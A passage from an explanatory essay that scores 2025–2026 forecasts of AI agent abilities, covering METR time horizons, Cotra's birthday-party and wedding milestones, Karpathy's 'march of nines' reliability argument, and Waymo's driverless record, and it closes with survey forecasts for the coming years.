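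Seven weeks later, Cotra thought this forecast was far too low. METR had by then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she guessed that agents' horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Part of her evidence came from 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours each. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

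So far, Cotra's first forecast looks better than her second. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November, and at the doubling pace it measured, the longest would reach about 35 hours by December 31. However, METR used a new and harder set of tasks, so the same models might have had longer horizons on tasks like those Cotra had in mind.

### A theorem before a birthday party

Cotra's forecasts about errands are more relevant to personal agents. In January she gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. It would have to find a date, send the invitations, track the replies, and order enough food and a cake within a budget. She gave a 20% chance that an AI could organise a wedding with 100 guests, which involves negotiating with caterers and photographers and keeping a seating plan up to date.

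When Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed these predictions on August 13, it was still unclear whether the one about the birthday party had come true. Every component seemed to exist, but Cotra had found no public example of an agent doing the whole job. She had asked two AI models to help with the scoring and got different answers: Claude Fable's was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra suspected that an agent might manage the party if someone spent more time and money on the setup than a child's party is worth. Agents clearly still couldn't handle the wedding, which she blamed on their poor reliability and judgment.

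In mathematics, by contrast, agents did better than she had expected. She had given a 20% chance that an AI would produce a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August she thought agents had beaten that prediction in spirit because they had solved more than a dozen open problems, although they might not yet have been able to write up the results well enough.

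AI could produce publishable mathematics before it could organise a party for 20 children because software can check a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If an agent overlooks a guest's nut allergy, the child could end up in hospital, and no program would catch the mistake beforehand.

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She added that she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

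### Scoring the forecasts

The table matches each forecast with the meaning of arrival that it mostly concerns, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Meaning of arrival | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey: 60% on OSWorld | End of 2025 | A demonstration works | Too low, the score was 72.6% |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | A demonstration works | Close, up to 27 hours in November |
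| *AI 2027*: agents on sale, but unreliable and little used | Mid-2025 | A product is on sale | Right |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | Many people use it | Right for programming, wrong for most other work |
| Kokotajlo: assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Many people use it | Right for programming, partly right elsewhere |
| Gates: one agent instead of many apps | November 2028 | Many people use it | Not yet due |
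| Marcus: unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | People leave it unsupervised | Right |
| Cotra: birthday party likely, wedding unlikely | End of 2026 | People leave it unsupervised | Party unclear in August, wedding not close |
| Karpathy: a decade until agents can work like employees | About 2035 | People leave it unsupervised | Not yet due |

Forecasts of what agents could do at their best were often too cautious, although *AI 2027*'s OSWorld figure was too high for its date. On unsupervised use, the cautious forecasters did better. Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, similarly says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

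Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the products more useful than even these optimistic forecasters had expected. But this doesn't show that agents are reliable, because the money paid for chatbots as well as agents, and a company can spend heavily on an agent while its staff check everything the agent does.

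### The march of nines

Karpathy based his forecast that agents would take a decade partly on his years at Tesla. Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. In a passage quoted in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and Rabanser and colleagues say much the same. Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there.

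That comes to 20 to 30 months for each additional nine of reliability. At this pace, an agent that now succeeds at 90% of someone's errands would need 40 to 60 months to reach 99.9%, and roughly seven to ten years to reach 99.999%, Rabanser and colleagues' strictest standard for high-stakes work.

METR's time horizons allow a rough check. In Ord's original formula, the chance of failing a short task is inversely proportional to the horizon, so each additional nine of reliability requires a horizon ten times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 12 months. In Hamilton's version, with k set to 0.6, each nine requires a horizon about 46 times as long, which takes about 20 months, the same as Tesla's fastest pace.

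The agreement could be a coincidence, because a longer horizon may not prevent occasional failures on very easy tasks. Karpathy's rule is also about work rather than time. AI companies put more money and computing power into their models each year, so the same work could take less time.

### What Waymo's record shows

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, self-driving cars still seem far off in 2023. He was too pessimistic. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. By this measure, the cars are about three quarters of a nine more reliable than people, in Karpathy's terms.

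Even so, California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

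This record lacks the several years of failure rates needed to confirm that each added nine of reliability takes equal work. But it shows that a system can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle an unusual situation. Several cars made the same mistake because they run the same software, and copies of an agent could share a fault in the same way. Waymo kept driving on city streets while it dealt with the problem on freeways. Similarly, a user could let an agent manage the calendar unsupervised but still approve payments themselves.

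Software agents have some advantages over self-driving cars. Developers can let an agent practise in thousands of virtual machines, where a wrong click harms nobody. A new version can reach every customer within a day, whereas Waymo has to prepare for each city, which Newport calls slow and costly. An agent that gets confused while comparing flights can stop and ask, but a car in fast traffic can't do that as easily. Many errands also require far less reliability than driving does.

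Other differences favour cars. Driving is one job with published rules, while a personal agent may have to fill in a tax form and then draw up a seating plan, and a good record on one task shows little about the other. People notice a crash, but agents often fail without anyone noticing. Waymo can compare its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody has a similar count for the errands agents run. Agents also face prompt injection and apps that block them.

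Agents will probably handle low-stakes, reversible errands unsupervised sooner than the car analogy suggests. Payments and legal documents may take longer than it suggests, because mistakes are harder to notice and attackers have more to gain.

### Forecasts for the next few years

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 2037 for the public. When the survey began on April 20, AI could succeed at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. All three groups expected that task length to rise to between three and four hours by the end of the year.

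These forecasts imply that progress will slow. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizons have, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours by about January 2027. Either the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than that, or the forecasters were too cautious again.

The survey also asked about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. So experts expect about 20 years between AI that usually completes a day's programming and AI that can do nearly any desk job very well.

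Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a much shorter gap because they think AI will speed up its own development. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding as 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s. The group has since moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

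Cotra describes another way progress could speed up. Very few jobs are a single year-long task, because teams split large projects into pieces that each take days or weeks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. She doubts this would fully work, because team members also rely on a shared, unwritten sense of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The argument also depends on consistent success, which is much harder to achieve than a 50% horizon of 80 hours.

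Gates's deadline of November 2028 comes before most of these dates and is the only one about what people do with their own devices. Better models won't be enough to meet it. If the messaging, shopping and banking apps that now block agents still do in 2028, people will have to keep opening them by hand.
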